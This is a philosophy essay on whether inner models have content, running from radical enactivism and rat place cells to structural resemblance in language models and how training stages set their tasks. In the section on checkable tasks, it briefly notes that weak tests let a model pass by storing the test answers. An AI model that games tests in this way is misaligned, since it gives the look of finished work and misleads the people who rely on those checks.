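Roelofs, in *Why Imagining Requires Content* (2018), grants that we can explain the use of an existing model without mentioning content, but argues that Hutto and Myin have overlooked how a model comes to match its target and keeps matching it. Someone doing the rotation task might imagine the wrong shape from the start, let the right one shrink or bend as it turns, or notice that her image no longer matches and do nothing about it. Since people usually avoid these failures, something must be checking the image against the shape and adjusting the image. Roelofs calls this process shaping.

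According to Roelofs, the external object sets conditions that a model undergoing shaping has to meet, and when the model violates them, the shaping process responds with what we would naturally call a correction. These look like correctness conditions in Hutto and Myin's own sense. Shaping also determines which respects of resemblance matter. If the process corrects the angles of an imagined shape and ignores its colour, the image presents the shape by its angles. This would partly answer Hutto and Myin's complaint that biology can't specify what a frog's signal represents its target as.

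Roelofs also answers the remark about "taking". In Hutto and Myin's vocabulary, to take things to be a certain way is to be in a contentful state. So they require the woman who rotates a shape to represent her own image as matching it, whereas their critics claim only that she represents the shape by means of the image. Similarly, a man who says it is raining makes a claim about the weather and needn't also make one about his sentence.

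Roelofs then adds an attendant to the dinner, who dresses the colleague to look like the ambassador, checks him all evening and corrects him when he departs from the likeness. Roelofs admits it still isn't obvious that the colleague represents the ambassador, but thinks conditions of accuracy are clearly involved. They are, but the attendant knows what the ambassador is like, so those conditions may come from the attendant's thoughts, just as the mistake about the sleeves came from the tailor's.

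*Similarity-Based Cognition* gives an example without any such person. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto are answering Jonny Lee, who argued that a system's ability to detect its own mismatches is a reason to credit it with content. They imagine a system with a set of keys, one of which opens a lock. When a key won't turn, the system tries the next. It detects a mismatch and responds sensibly to it without representing that anything is the case. *In Defence of Radically Enactive Imagination* (2022) likewise replies to Roelofs that radical enactivists have more resources for describing basic imagining than the objection assumes.

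Roelofs could say that this system only swaps keys and never shapes one. But a machine could shape a key the way locksmiths sometimes do, by putting a blank into the lock, turning it until the pins leave marks, filing the metal at the marks, and repeating this until the lock opens. The machine would remove each mismatch it found between the key and the lock, and would ignore the key's colour. Yet a half-finished key isn't false, so correction alone doesn't produce correctness conditions. However, nothing uses the key as a guide to the lock when the lock is absent, whereas the person in the rotation task uses her image in that way.

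A thermostat doesn't combine correction with this kind of use either, because it changes the room to match its setting, whereas shaping changes the model to suit its target. A clock that controls an office's heating is a better test. Its states follow one another as the hours do, and it turns the boiler on at six. It runs by itself all night, and once a day it picks up a radio signal and resets itself if it has drifted. It therefore meets all four of Gładziejewski's conditions: it resembles its target, guides action, works while detached and detects error. If it has lost an hour overnight and the office is cold at seven, people will say the clock was wrong. Radical enactivists can answer that it is wrong only by the standards of the people who built it to keep time.

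Now suppose that the clock is right and the radio signal is an hour slow. The clock detects a mismatch, resets itself and becomes wrong. Removing mismatches with a signal is therefore different from removing errors about the time. The same was true at the frosted door, where the woman's brain reduced its divergence to zero and moved further from the truth. To say that the reset made the clock wrong, we must already know that its target is the time and not the signal, and we can't learn this from the process of correction.

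So Roelofs needs something to make the outside object, rather than the incoming signal, the source of the correctness conditions. The natural candidate is the function of the process. Roelofs moves toward this view in a note, suggesting that teleosemantics can take into account the continual shaping of a state during one lifetime as well as evolution. This is reasonable, but it again raises the question of whether a state that fails in its function is thereby false.

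Facchin also concludes that basic images have content, but he starts from conditions found in enactivist writing, including five from Mark Rowlands. These five require a vehicle of content to carry information about its target, to have the function of tracking the target or helping to track it, to be able to misrepresent it, to belong to a wider system of representations, and to be able to operate when the target is absent. Facchin argues that the images in basic imagination, which he identifies with the sensory signals that a predictive brain generates, meet all five. Radical enactivists could accept most of the list, but they would say that a generated signal can fail to match the incoming signal without misrepresenting it.

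### What accuracy explains

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, agree that resemblance alone isn't enough for content. They consider a system with a task, where some part of the system resembles something relevant to the task and success depends on how close the resemblance is. They argue that calling that part accurate or inaccurate picks out this relation between the part, its target and the outcome. They think we do the same when we explain how tourists get around London by saying they have an accurate Underground map. On their view, it makes no difference that people made the map and evolution made the brain.

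Shea has defended a similar view against Egan, who regards content as a gloss on a theory. She objected that robust correlations between an organism's inner parts and things outside it can explain its successes without mentioning content. In a reply to reviewers of his book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea answered that correlations can sometimes explain how an organism reliably produces an outcome, but not why only some of the outcomes it reliably produces count as successes. To explain that, we need to cite the processes, such as natural selection and learning, that preserved the behaviour because of what it achieved.

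Shea (2021) gave a related answer to another reviewer, Robert Rupert, who thought Shea's view of what cognitive science explains was too narrow. Shea replied that misrepresentation characteristically explains why something later goes wrong, often in behaviour, and that correct representation explains why things go well. He doesn't mean "well" as praise, since catching a falling child and stabbing someone in the heart can both be successes in his sense.

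The delivery van that picked the wrong town shows how far this reply succeeds. Its computer chose C because the activation for C had slipped, which left a gap of 0.05 between B and C and a gap of 0.1 between A and B. This fully explains the computer's output. But if C had been only five kilometres from B, the computer would have chosen the right town using the same activations and subtraction. So we can't tell from the internal causes alone that the van made a mistake. We also need to know the distances, and that the van's learning preserved whatever got it to the nearer town. A representationalist sums this up by saying that the van represented C as five kilometres away when it was 20.

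That is a good answer to anyone who wants to explain behaviour by internal causes alone, but Hutto and Myin don't want to do that. They can also say that the gap between the activations for B and C had shrunk while the distance between B and C had not, and that learning had tuned the van to go by the gaps. From these facts we can already work out which settings will send the van to the wrong town. Adding that the van falsely represented the distance doesn't help us predict any further mistakes.

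Shea could reply that content isn't an additional fact. On his theory, a state's content consists in a collection of causal facts like these, so knowing those facts doesn't make content superfluous, just as knowing how fast a gas's molecules are moving doesn't make its temperature superfluous. But physicists identify temperature with molecular motion because the motion does what they already knew temperature to do. We should therefore ask whether Shea's collection of facts does what accuracy does. For one thing, people can succeed even when their beliefs are inaccurate, as when a man with a false belief about the train times still catches his train.

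If all the van ever does is compare gaps, the only fact about the road that matters for its task is which town is nearer. Suppose the activation for C is 0.35, so that the gap between B and C is 0.15 instead of 0.2. The gaps are still in the right order, and the van still picks the right town. "Accurate" then means little more than "leads to the right town", and the charge of superfluity seems fair.

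The van's second task is to decide whether its battery will last as far as C. It has learned that a gap of 0.1 goes with ten kilometres, so it treats the gap of 0.15 as 15 kilometres. Its battery is good for 18 kilometres, so the van sets out, but it stops two kilometres short. The gap worked for choosing the nearer town but not for planning the trip, and the van would also be late for any arrival time based on it. The same inaccuracy explains both failures, and it was already present when the van chose the right town.

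Hutto and Myin could again say that a correspondence failed to hold. But to say that a gap of 0.15 fails to correspond to 20 kilometres, they need the scale of 0.1 for every ten kilometres, which the van's learning established for all its tasks. That scale gives the distance there must be in the world for each gap to serve the van properly in all its uses. It is hard to see what a correctness condition would add to that.

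They might answer that the scale only determines which conditions suit the van, and that many things have conditions that suit them. A shoe of a certain size suits a foot of a certain length, whether for walking or for running, but a shoe is never false of a foot. Unlike the shoe, however, the gap is used in calculations. The van's computer, for example, compares it with the charge in the battery or divides it by a speed to get a time, and these operations make sense only if the gap stands for a distance. Shea agrees with the psychologist Randy Gallistel that a state's content depends partly on operations of this kind. The calculations seem to be a real difference between the van and the shoe, though an enactivist may reply that they are only more physical processes.

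Even if content explained nothing, it could still exist. Shea points out that dark moths are common in a forest of dark trunks because predators caught the pale ones. That explanation doesn't mention natural selection, but natural selection is still going on. Shea is right about moths because biologists have an independent account of what natural selection is. The comparison helps the representationalist only if an account like Shea's is already a correct account of content.

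If someone insists that only agents can have content, Lee and Calder are willing to give up the word and say instead that brain structures have "schmontent" and are "schmaccurate" when they match their targets well enough for success. They think this would preserve more or less everything that matters to science. Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, makes a larger concession, treating content in the brain as a practical tool for building scientific models and not as a property of the brain states themselves. Gonçalves says this dissolves the hard problem of content. It does so by accepting Hutto and Myin's claim that the states themselves are neither true nor false.

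### How far the replies reach

Lee and Calder sort the objections to structural representation into five types, and the arguments from correction and from explanation don't answer all of them. One a priori objection comes from the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who hold that psychological words apply only to whole animals, so it is nonsense to say that a brain represents anything. Lee and Calder reply that science often finds the same property at several levels. Both planets and atoms rotate, for example. Roelofs and Shea don't answer this objection, but Hutto and Myin's case doesn't depend on it. In *Overly enactive imagination?*, Hutto resisted a conceptual argument from the other side, that imagining without content is inconceivable. He replied that purely conceptual grounds can't rule out contentless imagining in any way a naturalist should respect. Claims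 that brains couldn't have content should meet the same standard.

A second type of objection concerns function. Facchin argues that even simple detectors can meet Gładziejewski's conditions, since they too have some structure and an engineer could add detachment and error detection. The office clock example raises the same worry. Lee and Calder, who defend the account, say its supporters could look for a further condition, make the present ones more exact, treat representation as a matter of degree, or accept that a few detectors represent. One way to make the conditions more exact, based on the van example, is to ask how many different tasks use the same structure.

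The hard problem belongs to the third type, objections about content, and is the one Roelofs and Shea address most directly. They show why a structure's match with its target matters and which mismatches count as failures, but are less convincing on why such a failure should count as a falsehood.

The fourth type of objection is that some other theory is better. Dynamical theories, for instance, use equations to describe how brain, body and surroundings change together, without mentioning representations. In one experiment that Lee and Calder describe, people had to work out which way a gear would turn from the direction of another gear in the same arrangement. With practice, they switched from a laborious method to counting the gears, and the researchers predicted the switch from how disorderly the people's actions were. Hutto and Myin's charge that content is superfluous is partly an objection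 of this kind. Whether they are right depends on whether the best explanation of a particular ability includes content, and examples like the delegate can't settle that in advance.

The fifth type of objection concerns interpretation, for example whether predictive processing posits any structural representations. Lee and Calder don't defend a representational reading of it. Even if exploited resemblances always had content, the brain's generative model might not be such a resemblance, as Facchin argues.

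### Whether rats use their maps

The rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is the usual example of an exploited resemblance in a real animal. Each of its place cells fires mostly when the rat is in a certain spot, and the closer two cells' spots are, the more the cells tend to fire together.

In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded place cells while rats ran mazes in which a wrong turn added about three metres to the run. Rats often paused at the last junction, and during a pause the cells for places along one arm fired in sequence, followed by the cells for the other arm, whichever way the rat was facing. In 2013 Pfeiffer and Foster let rats forage in an arena two metres square with 36 marked locations. The rats kept returning to a home base that moved each day. Just before a rat set off, its place cells fired in a sequence that matched the path it was about to take.

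Many philosophers conclude that rats consult a map to plan their routes. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto object that planning would require another part of the brain to evaluate the sequences and choose between them. They quote Johnson and Redish, who themselves say that the sequences aren't sufficient for considering future possibilities. Lee and Calder reply that this is only a call for more evidence.

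Elisabeth Camp, another reviewer of Shea's book, described three possibilities that the evidence would have to distinguish. A rat's brain might store pairs of places the rat has travelled between, like a list of connecting flights. It might instead run through chains of place cells and use the time each step takes to measure distance. Or activity might spread through all the cells at once, as if the brain were looking at a whole map. Shea accepts that much of the evidence he cited fits the list, in which case two cells firing together wouldn't represent closeness at all. He would count the chains as structural representation, but would call only the spreading activity a cognitive map. He thinks newer findings in people favour the use of such a model, but agrees that the question is still open.

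### Which target a structure has

Resemblance alone can't pick out one target, since the van's activations matched dates as well as towns. Lee and Calder suggest two remedies, which they think a theorist could combine: using teleosemantics to determine what a structure is about, and looking at the task. They separate a structure's target, which is what the system applies it to, from its content, which is how things would have to be for the system to succeed in using it. When a rat runs a new maze using what it learned in an old one, the structure's target is the new maze, but its content is still the old one, so the rat goes wrong where the two mazes differ. This distinction lets them describe error, which a pure resemblance theory couldn't do.

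Shea narrows the content further by asking what causes a behaviour to persist. Suppose that a place cell fires when the rat is at a certain junction, that the junction has a black dot on the floor, and that landmarks appear there at certain angles. The cell's firing correlates with all three. But the rat got its food because it set off in a particular direction from that junction. The dot explains this only if we add that the dot is at the junction. Similarly, the darkness of a frog's prey doesn't explain how the frog got fed, so Shea rejects "small dark thing" as the content of the frog's signal in the simplified case that philosophers discuss. He allows that it may remain unclear whether the signal is about flies or about flying food.

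Dolega points out in *Moderate Predictive Processing* (2017) that predictive processing adds a difficulty of its own. Each level of the hierarchy predicts the one below, so the third level might be modelling cats and dogs, or it might be modelling the second level. A theorist can say that every level is ultimately about the causes of sensory input, but the mathematics doesn't require this. The same problem arose with the clock, whose target could be the time or the radio signal.

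Dolega also considers models that are useful but match nothing in the world. Suppose that an animal's model traces a rustling sound and a certain smell to one hidden thing, when in fact they only happen to go together in its valley. The model predicts well, and the animal thrives. On Lee and Calder's definition, the model's content is whatever must hold for the animal to succeed. Since the animal does succeed, that condition holds and the model isn't false, though it would be natural to call it false. This is awkward for representationalists, because useful falsehoods are the clearest evidence that accuracy differs from success. They would do better to consider what the animal would do in a wider range of situations. If it moved to a valley where the sound and the smell didn't occur together, several of its abilities would fail together.

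### What either side would have to show

Representationalists need a brain structure that does what the van's scale does. They would have to show that several abilities depend on it, and that a single change to it causes the failures we would expect if the animal had one thing about the world wrong. Suppose experimenters made two of a rat's place cells fire together more readily than usual. If the rat then chose a bad route, expected food before it arrived, and tried a short cut that didn't exist, as if the two places were closer than they are, this would be good evidence that the cells' relations stand for distances. Representationalists would still have to explain why such a structure is false and not merely unsuitable. Its role in calculations is a promising place to start.

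Radical enactivists would have to explain the same failures by correspondence and history, without a rule that assigns each inner state a condition in the world. If they need such a rule, they have to explain why it doesn't amount to content. They answer that nothing is true or false without practices of making and correcting claims. To make that more than a definition, they would need the missing account of how a whole group can be wrong together, and a reason to think that nothing in a rat's brain could be wrong without such practices. Otherwise, their disagreement with Lee and Calder would be mostly about whether to use the word "content".

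## Structural resemblance in language models

Researchers can read all the activations of a language model, an artificial neural network that produces text, and alter any of them while it runs. A similar experiment on a rat would be hard, because neuroscientists would have to change how readily two of its place cells fire together and then watch every route it takes. But unlike rats, many language models have dealt only with text. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether a resemblance inside such a model could be about cities and colours or only about words. Williams (not Daniel Williams, who defends inner models in the brain) assumes that a resemblance can have content if a system exploits it. Radical enactivists deny this, but the question of what a model's internal structure resembles is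 worth answering either way.

### Text-bound models and the octopus

Williams calls a model text-bound if its inputs, outputs and training data are all text, apart from feedback signals from people. Most language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For example, "statistical relationship" might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The network receives the beginning of a passage and gives each possible next token a probability. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

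The training program reduces surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the text that came next. The same quantity appears in the mathematics of predictive processing. If a passage begins "The capital of Poland is" and the network gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2, the surprise is about 1.6 nats when "Warsaw" comes next. At a probability of 0.8, it is about 0.2 nats. The program lowers the average surprise over an enormous number of passages and does not check whether they are true.

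In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that this kind of training can't teach a model what words mean. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders with the sort of thing the other would have sent. The islander may find the replies sensible, but the octopus has never come across a coconut and can't connect the signal for "coconut" with the fruit. Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't understand its own messages. They were writing about understanding language, but Williams thinks the example raises a similar problem for inner representations.

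The octopus thought experiment is most convincing if content requires causal contact or covariance with the thing represented. One might reply that the octopus has indirect contact, since its states covary with the word "coconut", which covaries with coconuts. Williams thinks this reply faces a serious obstacle, because people often talk about things that are absent, imaginary or in the future.

Resemblance seemed to offer a better way around the problem because it doesn't require contact with the thing represented. A cartographer who has never visited an island can draw a good map of it from other people's letters. If the octopus's stored patterns came to be arranged like the things on the island, perhaps they could be about the island too. Anders Søgaard, who studies language models, has answered Bender and Koller along these lines.

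### Maps of colour, space and time

Early support for structural resemblance came from a study of colour terms. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev, Søgaard and colleagues used data from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples. From these data, they placed 18 common English colour terms in a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look. They then recorded the activations that the same terms produced in three language models of the time and tested whether terms for similar colours produced similar activations.

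The match with colour space was real but modest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the language model BERT scored 0.24 to 0.26 at its best layers when the colour terms appeared in sentences. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. But fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near, scored 0.23, so much of the resemblance could be obtained without a language model.

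Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world in the activations of pretrained Llama-2 models. They ran 39,585 place names through the models and fitted a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from a weighted sum of the activations. On places left out of the fitting, the probe explained about 91 per cent of the variation in position for the largest model. The same method explained 84 per cent of the variation in when historical figures died, but only 36 per cent of the variation in position for places within New York City.

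Some philosophers took this as strong evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the clear organisation of places and events suggests representations that "go beyond mere statistical associations". Williams thinks this conclusion is premature. Structural resemblances are easy to find, so a given one may be a coincidence. It may also be a side effect of the model tracking something else. Suppose the way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" has a structure that resembles that of the colours. A model that tracked only this word use would then also resemble the colours, even if its resemblance to the colours did nothing to explain its success.

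### Word statistics that resemble the world

Recent work makes the side-effect explanation more plausible than it was when the maps first appeared. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, set out to explain why the twelve months form a ring in the activations of language models. They start from the observation that writers mention December and January together more often than December and June. Suppose that how often two months appear near each other depends only on the time between them. Let P(i) be how often month i appears and P(i,j) how often months i and j appear close together. Then

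P(i,j) = P(i) P(j) C(d),

where d is the time between the two months and C is some function of that time. In real text, C falls as d grows.

Simple word-vector methods give two words similar vectors if they appear together more often than by chance. Karkada and colleagues prove that if vectors work this way, each pair of coordinates in a month's vector follows a cosine and a sine of the month's position in the year. The most important pair completes one cycle a year, so it has the form cos θ and sin θ, where θ increases by 30 degrees each month. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so the months form a ring in calendar order. The researchers found the predicted shape both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model.

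The ring of months survived even when researchers deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so a handful of strongly seasonal words is enough to put the months back in order. The ring's resemblance to the calendar is therefore not a coincidence. It comes from seasonal patterns in the text, which exist because people's activities change with the seasons and they write about them.

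Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, raised the same doubt about the maps of places, using the same place names and kind of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark. The table compares language models with two kinds of fixed vector on 5,984 places not used to fit the probes. GloVe has one vector for each word, so a place gets the average of the vectors for the words in its name. Wikipedia2Vec also has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so it can distinguish places that share a name.

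| Source of the vectors | Variation explained (latitude, longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 48%, 55% | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 79%, 79% | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 77%, 81% | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B, a larger language model | 89%, 90% | 758 km |

The fixed vectors do well partly because of patterns that are not themselves geographic. Barenholtz found that names of eastern places lie closer to words in British spelling, such as "centred" and "organising", and names of western places lie closer to names of American universities.

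The 90 per cent figure is also less impressive than it looks, because we could explain about 96 per cent of the variation by knowing only which country each place was in and guessing the average position of that country's places. Gurnee and Tegmark foresaw this problem and tested their probes on countries they had left out entirely. The error rose from about 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and the probe still tended to put the missing countries in the right direction. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, however, all the probes did worse than always guessing the average position.

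Still, Llama-2's activations contain more than country labels. After Barenholtz removed everything the country predicted, a new probe could still put places within a country roughly in order, with a correlation of about 0.55 for latitude. Barenholtz concludes that reading a map out of a language model doesn't show whether it has an inner model of the world, because fixed word associations contain much of the same map. That leaves open what the model does with the structure.

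### Whether models use the structure

Williams adopts Shea's two-part account of exploitation, on which the model's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its inner states, and the match between those relations and a target must help explain the model's success. For evidence on the first part, he cites *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). The researchers studied GPT-2 Medium, a small language model that processes a prompt in layers, each of which adds to a running list of numbers, or vector. They asked it for the capital of Poland and translated the running vector into words at each layer. At layer 18 the vector stood for "Poland". Layer 19 added another vector, and the result stood for "Warsaw". The researchers saved the added vector and inserted it while the model was processing nonsense text that repeated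 the words "table mug free China". The model's top prediction became "Beijing".

A simple example shows how adding the same vector could lead from many countries to their capitals. Suppose Poland is at (2, 1) and Warsaw at (2, 4), while China is at (5, 1) and Beijing at (5, 4). Adding (0, 3) to either country's vector gives its capital's vector. The vectors for Warsaw and Poland are related in the same way as those for Beijing and China, just as both cities are the capitals of their countries.

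The trick was unreliable. Across all the countries, the saved vector raised the right capital from roughly tenth to third place in the model's predictions. The capital came first in 21.3 per cent of cases, and the vector had no real effect in about 37 per cent. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries that its training text rarely mentioned. Sometimes it predicted the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests another reason such arithmetic fails. A model's activations also record that "boat" starts with b and rhymes with "coat", and the arithmetic works only on the part of them that concerns meaning.

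This result shows that adding a certain vector tends to produce capitals. It doesn't show that the model ever carries out the first part of exploitation, which would mean comparing France with Paris and applying the difference to Poland, like the delivery van's computer subtracting one activation from another. Williams says he is speculating when he supposes that some models do this.

Gurnee and Tegmark found limited evidence that Llama-2 uses its representation of time. When they held one neuron at different values while the model completed sentences about when a song, film or book was written, the predicted decade changed. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, went further by altering a model's representation of places. They fitted a probe for latitude and longitude to GPT-Neo, a small model, and used it to push the activations for a city towards or away from those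 that matched its true position. They then had the model complete sentences saying which country the city is in. Accuracy fell almost to zero after pushes away from the true position but rose by only 0.0018 after pushes towards it, perhaps because the model was already doing about as well as it could.

The fall is weaker evidence than it seems. Unlike a push towards the true position, a push away from it has no natural stopping point and may leave activations unlike any that the model normally produces. The model might then fail at tasks unrelated to geography. Chen and colleagues ran a more telling test by moving a city to a particular wrong place. They trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then pushed Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, as the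 spatial hypothesis predicts, but the classifier still answered Japan.

Newer studies have produced more precise effects. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a three-dimensional structure in a model's activations that corresponded to the positions of objects in the prompt. Moving the activations along one of its directions, such as left or up, produced the intended relation in 74.3 per cent of cases, and in all 100 trials for "above". *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that removing the internal features that seemed to matter most for spatial reasoning lowered accuracy by 29 per cent on orientation tasks and by 14.5 per cent on tasks that required following spatial instructions. Removing features unrelated to space made almost no difference. Replacing activations in the middle layers with those for a different spatial situation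 shifted the model's answers towards that situation.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering a model by moving its activations in a straight line with moving them along the curved surface where they normally lie. The activations for the months form a ring, so a straight line from January to July crosses the middle, where there is no month, while the curved path passes through the months in between. Staying on the surface avoids the worry that steering produces abnormal activations.

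These studies are strong evidence that some models are sensitive to their inner spatial structure. They provide less evidence about the second part of exploitation. Altering a structure built from word statistics would also change the model's answers, so we still need to know whether the model succeeds because its structure matches real spatial relations or because it matches those statistics.

### Warsaw and Kraków

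To explain a language model's success, we need to know what its task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news gets little publicity at first and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that has not been retrained still answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next word, which is still "Warsaw".

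Williams chooses between these descriptions by applying Shea's idea that a system's tasks depend on what stabilised its behaviour in the past. For a language model, the relevant history is its training. Next-token training rewards the model for predicting the token that came next in the text, whether or not the text was true. If most writers had got Poland's capital wrong, training would have made the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Williams concludes that a model trained only this way has the task of producing probable text.

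Many models then go through a second stage, in which human reviewers choose the better of two answers. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They may ask the reviewers to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. A false answer then does badly because it is false, so Williams thinks that a model with this training can have the task of giving true answers. On his view, the reply "Warsaw" would be a success for the first model and a failure for the second.

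The distinction between next-token training and human feedback is a good one, but human feedback doesn't guarantee a standard of truth. Suppose Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw within the past few weeks and the reviewers haven't heard. They will prefer "Warsaw", and the training will reinforce it. The standard might therefore be what reviewers believe, a problem like that of the office clock that reset itself by a slow radio signal. Williams could answer that reviewers approve of most answers because the answers are true, especially if they look things up, so truth explains why the behaviour lasted. But people also write "Warsaw" mostly because Warsaw is the capital, so truth helps to explain next-token training as well. The two kinds of training seem to differ in which errors they can catch, since a reviewer with an atlas can mark down a falsehood that every passage in the training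 text repeats.

### Tightening one match at a time

A model whose only task is to predict text might still do so by modelling the world. Williams gives the example of a prompt written in the voice of someone who is bad at geography. A model could work out a country's real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Or it could rely on which words tend to go together, without using anything that matches real countries and capitals. Both methods would produce probable text.

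Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits its match to the real relations or to the word statistics. Researchers would adjust the activations at some layer to match the real relations more closely in one run and the word statistics more closely in another. Whichever change helps more is evidence that the model exploits the corresponding match. The experiment works only if the two structures differ somewhere, and he expects they do. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja".

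Suppose a model trained only to predict the next token gives the actual next word an average probability of 0.60 over many passages about countries. Changing the model's internal structure to match real capitals more closely raises the average to 0.64, while changing it to match word statistics more closely raises it to only 0.61. That would suggest that the model predicts text using a structure that matches the world. For a model also trained on human feedback, researchers would instead count its true answers. The two measures could favour different structures even if the models were otherwise alike.

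By this standard, Chen and colleagues' experiment was incomplete, because they altered the match with real geography but no match with word statistics, and so had nothing to compare the effect with. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although next-token training had trained their models to produce probable text. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* does compare spatial features with unrelated ones. This comparison shows that the spatial features matter, but not whether they matter because they match space or because they match the way people write about it.

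The test also depends on which word statistics we choose. If we count only how often two words appear near each other, "Sydney" may score higher than "Canberra". If we count which word follows "The capital of Australia is", "Canberra" presumably scores higher, and the statistics closely match the facts. A defender of the rival hypothesis can therefore keep moving to richer statistics. Barenholtz similarly allows that Llama-2's advantage over fixed vectors could come from a more sophisticated record of word associations. As the statistics get richer, they differ less from the facts, until the only cases left to test are those where nearly everyone writes something false. Those cases are rare and may be hard to find in large enough numbers. A positive result would still rule out the simpler statistical explanations, which are the ones that critics of the maps have tested.

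### Yetman's argument for representations

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether language models use representations at all, and leaves open whether those representations concern text or the world. On this account, an inner state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information to behave robustly in relation to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it persists through small changes in circumstances.

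The main alternative Yetman considers is a look-up table, a stored list of inputs with an output for each. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no entry for 13 × 13. Yetman attributes a similar view to several critics of language models, including Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that the models only reproduce patterns in their input.

Yetman's best evidence against this view is a small model that researchers trained on millions of lists of Othello moves, with no description of the board or the rules. One version, trained without a quarter of all the ways a game can develop, still proposed legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary games. In a follow-up study, other researchers used a probe to read from the activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty. When they altered the activations to flip a square from one player to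 the other, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Late in a game, however, the model often computed its move before it had computed the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then.

In a second experiment, researchers gave a model 60 examples pairing colour names with numerical codes, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that each code went with the wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did about as well, at 36 per cent. When they paired the codes and names at random, it scored only 13 per cent, so it seems to have relied on the relations between colours.

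Yetman argues persuasively that these models aren't look-up tables, but that doesn't make a model of the world the only alternative. A probe can locate cities it wasn't trained on from GloVe vectors, which are built from word statistics. Yetman could accept this and say that the vectors represent those statistics. The Othello model doesn't settle whether language models represent where cities are, because a list of moves determines the position of every piece, which makes the board a kind of summary of the text. No list of sentences about Poland determines where its capital is, as the Kraków example shows.

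Yetman also leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for representation, because accuracy and success do not always go together. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways still serves a driver who stays on them, and someone who always holds a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably fail. These are fair objections to tying representation closely to success. But without a condition on misrepresentation, something that cannot be false could count as a representation. By the definition Hutto and Myin use, it would have no content. A radical enactivist could therefore accept nearly everything Yetman says about the Othello model and dispute only the word "representation".

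### Checkable tasks and tools

Developers now commonly add a further stage of training, in which a program checks the model's work and rewards it for correct results. The model might solve mathematics problems with known answers or write code that must pass a set of tests. Williams doesn't discuss this kind of training, but his reasoning extends to it fairly naturally. The inputs and outputs may still be text, so the model can remain text-bound, but the standard of success changes. Suppose most programmers make the same mistake in a certain function. Next-token training would reinforce the mistake, and a careless reviewer might approve it, but the function would fail when the test program ran it.

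Programming tests make it easier to argue that a text-bound model can have tasks whose success depends on something besides what people write. But passing them gives a model no standard for claims about coconuts or capitals. The tests may also be poor. If they try a sorting function on only three lists, a function that stores those three answers will pass, and we could then say that the model's task was to pass the tests, not to sort.

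Tools also change the premise, because a model that can search the web, run programs or operate a browser receives text that depends on what it has just done. Williams mentions a system that acts in a web browser as an intermediate case between a text-only chatbot and a robot. In the Kraków example, a model with a search tool might find the government's announcement and give the right answer while most people were still getting it wrong. By Williams's reasoning, however, connecting a model to a search engine doesn't by itself give it a new task, because its tasks depend on what its training rewarded. If developers also reward a model for booking train tickets, but only if the booking goes through, its success depends on whether the train has a free seat.

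The octopus would be in a similar position if the cable also controlled a crane on the beach, and if it got a crab each time the crane delivered a coconut to the islander. It would still send and receive only signals, but it would keep the habits that delivered coconuts. It might do this with a structure that matches the beach, or with a long list of which signals tend to bring crabs. To find out which, we would have to run Williams's experiment on it, making each match closer in turn and counting the coconuts delivered.

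## Content in AI models if radical enactivism is right

If the octopus with the crane used an inner structure that matches the beach, Williams could say that the structure is about the beach. Radical enactivists would disagree, because they deny that using a resemblance gives anything correctness conditions. But the octopus also sends messages such as "The coconut is on the sand". Radical enactivists accept that people's sentences can be true or false, which leaves open whether the octopus's messages can be too. A language model raises the same question, since it learned from text produced through the practices to which Hutto and Myin trace content.

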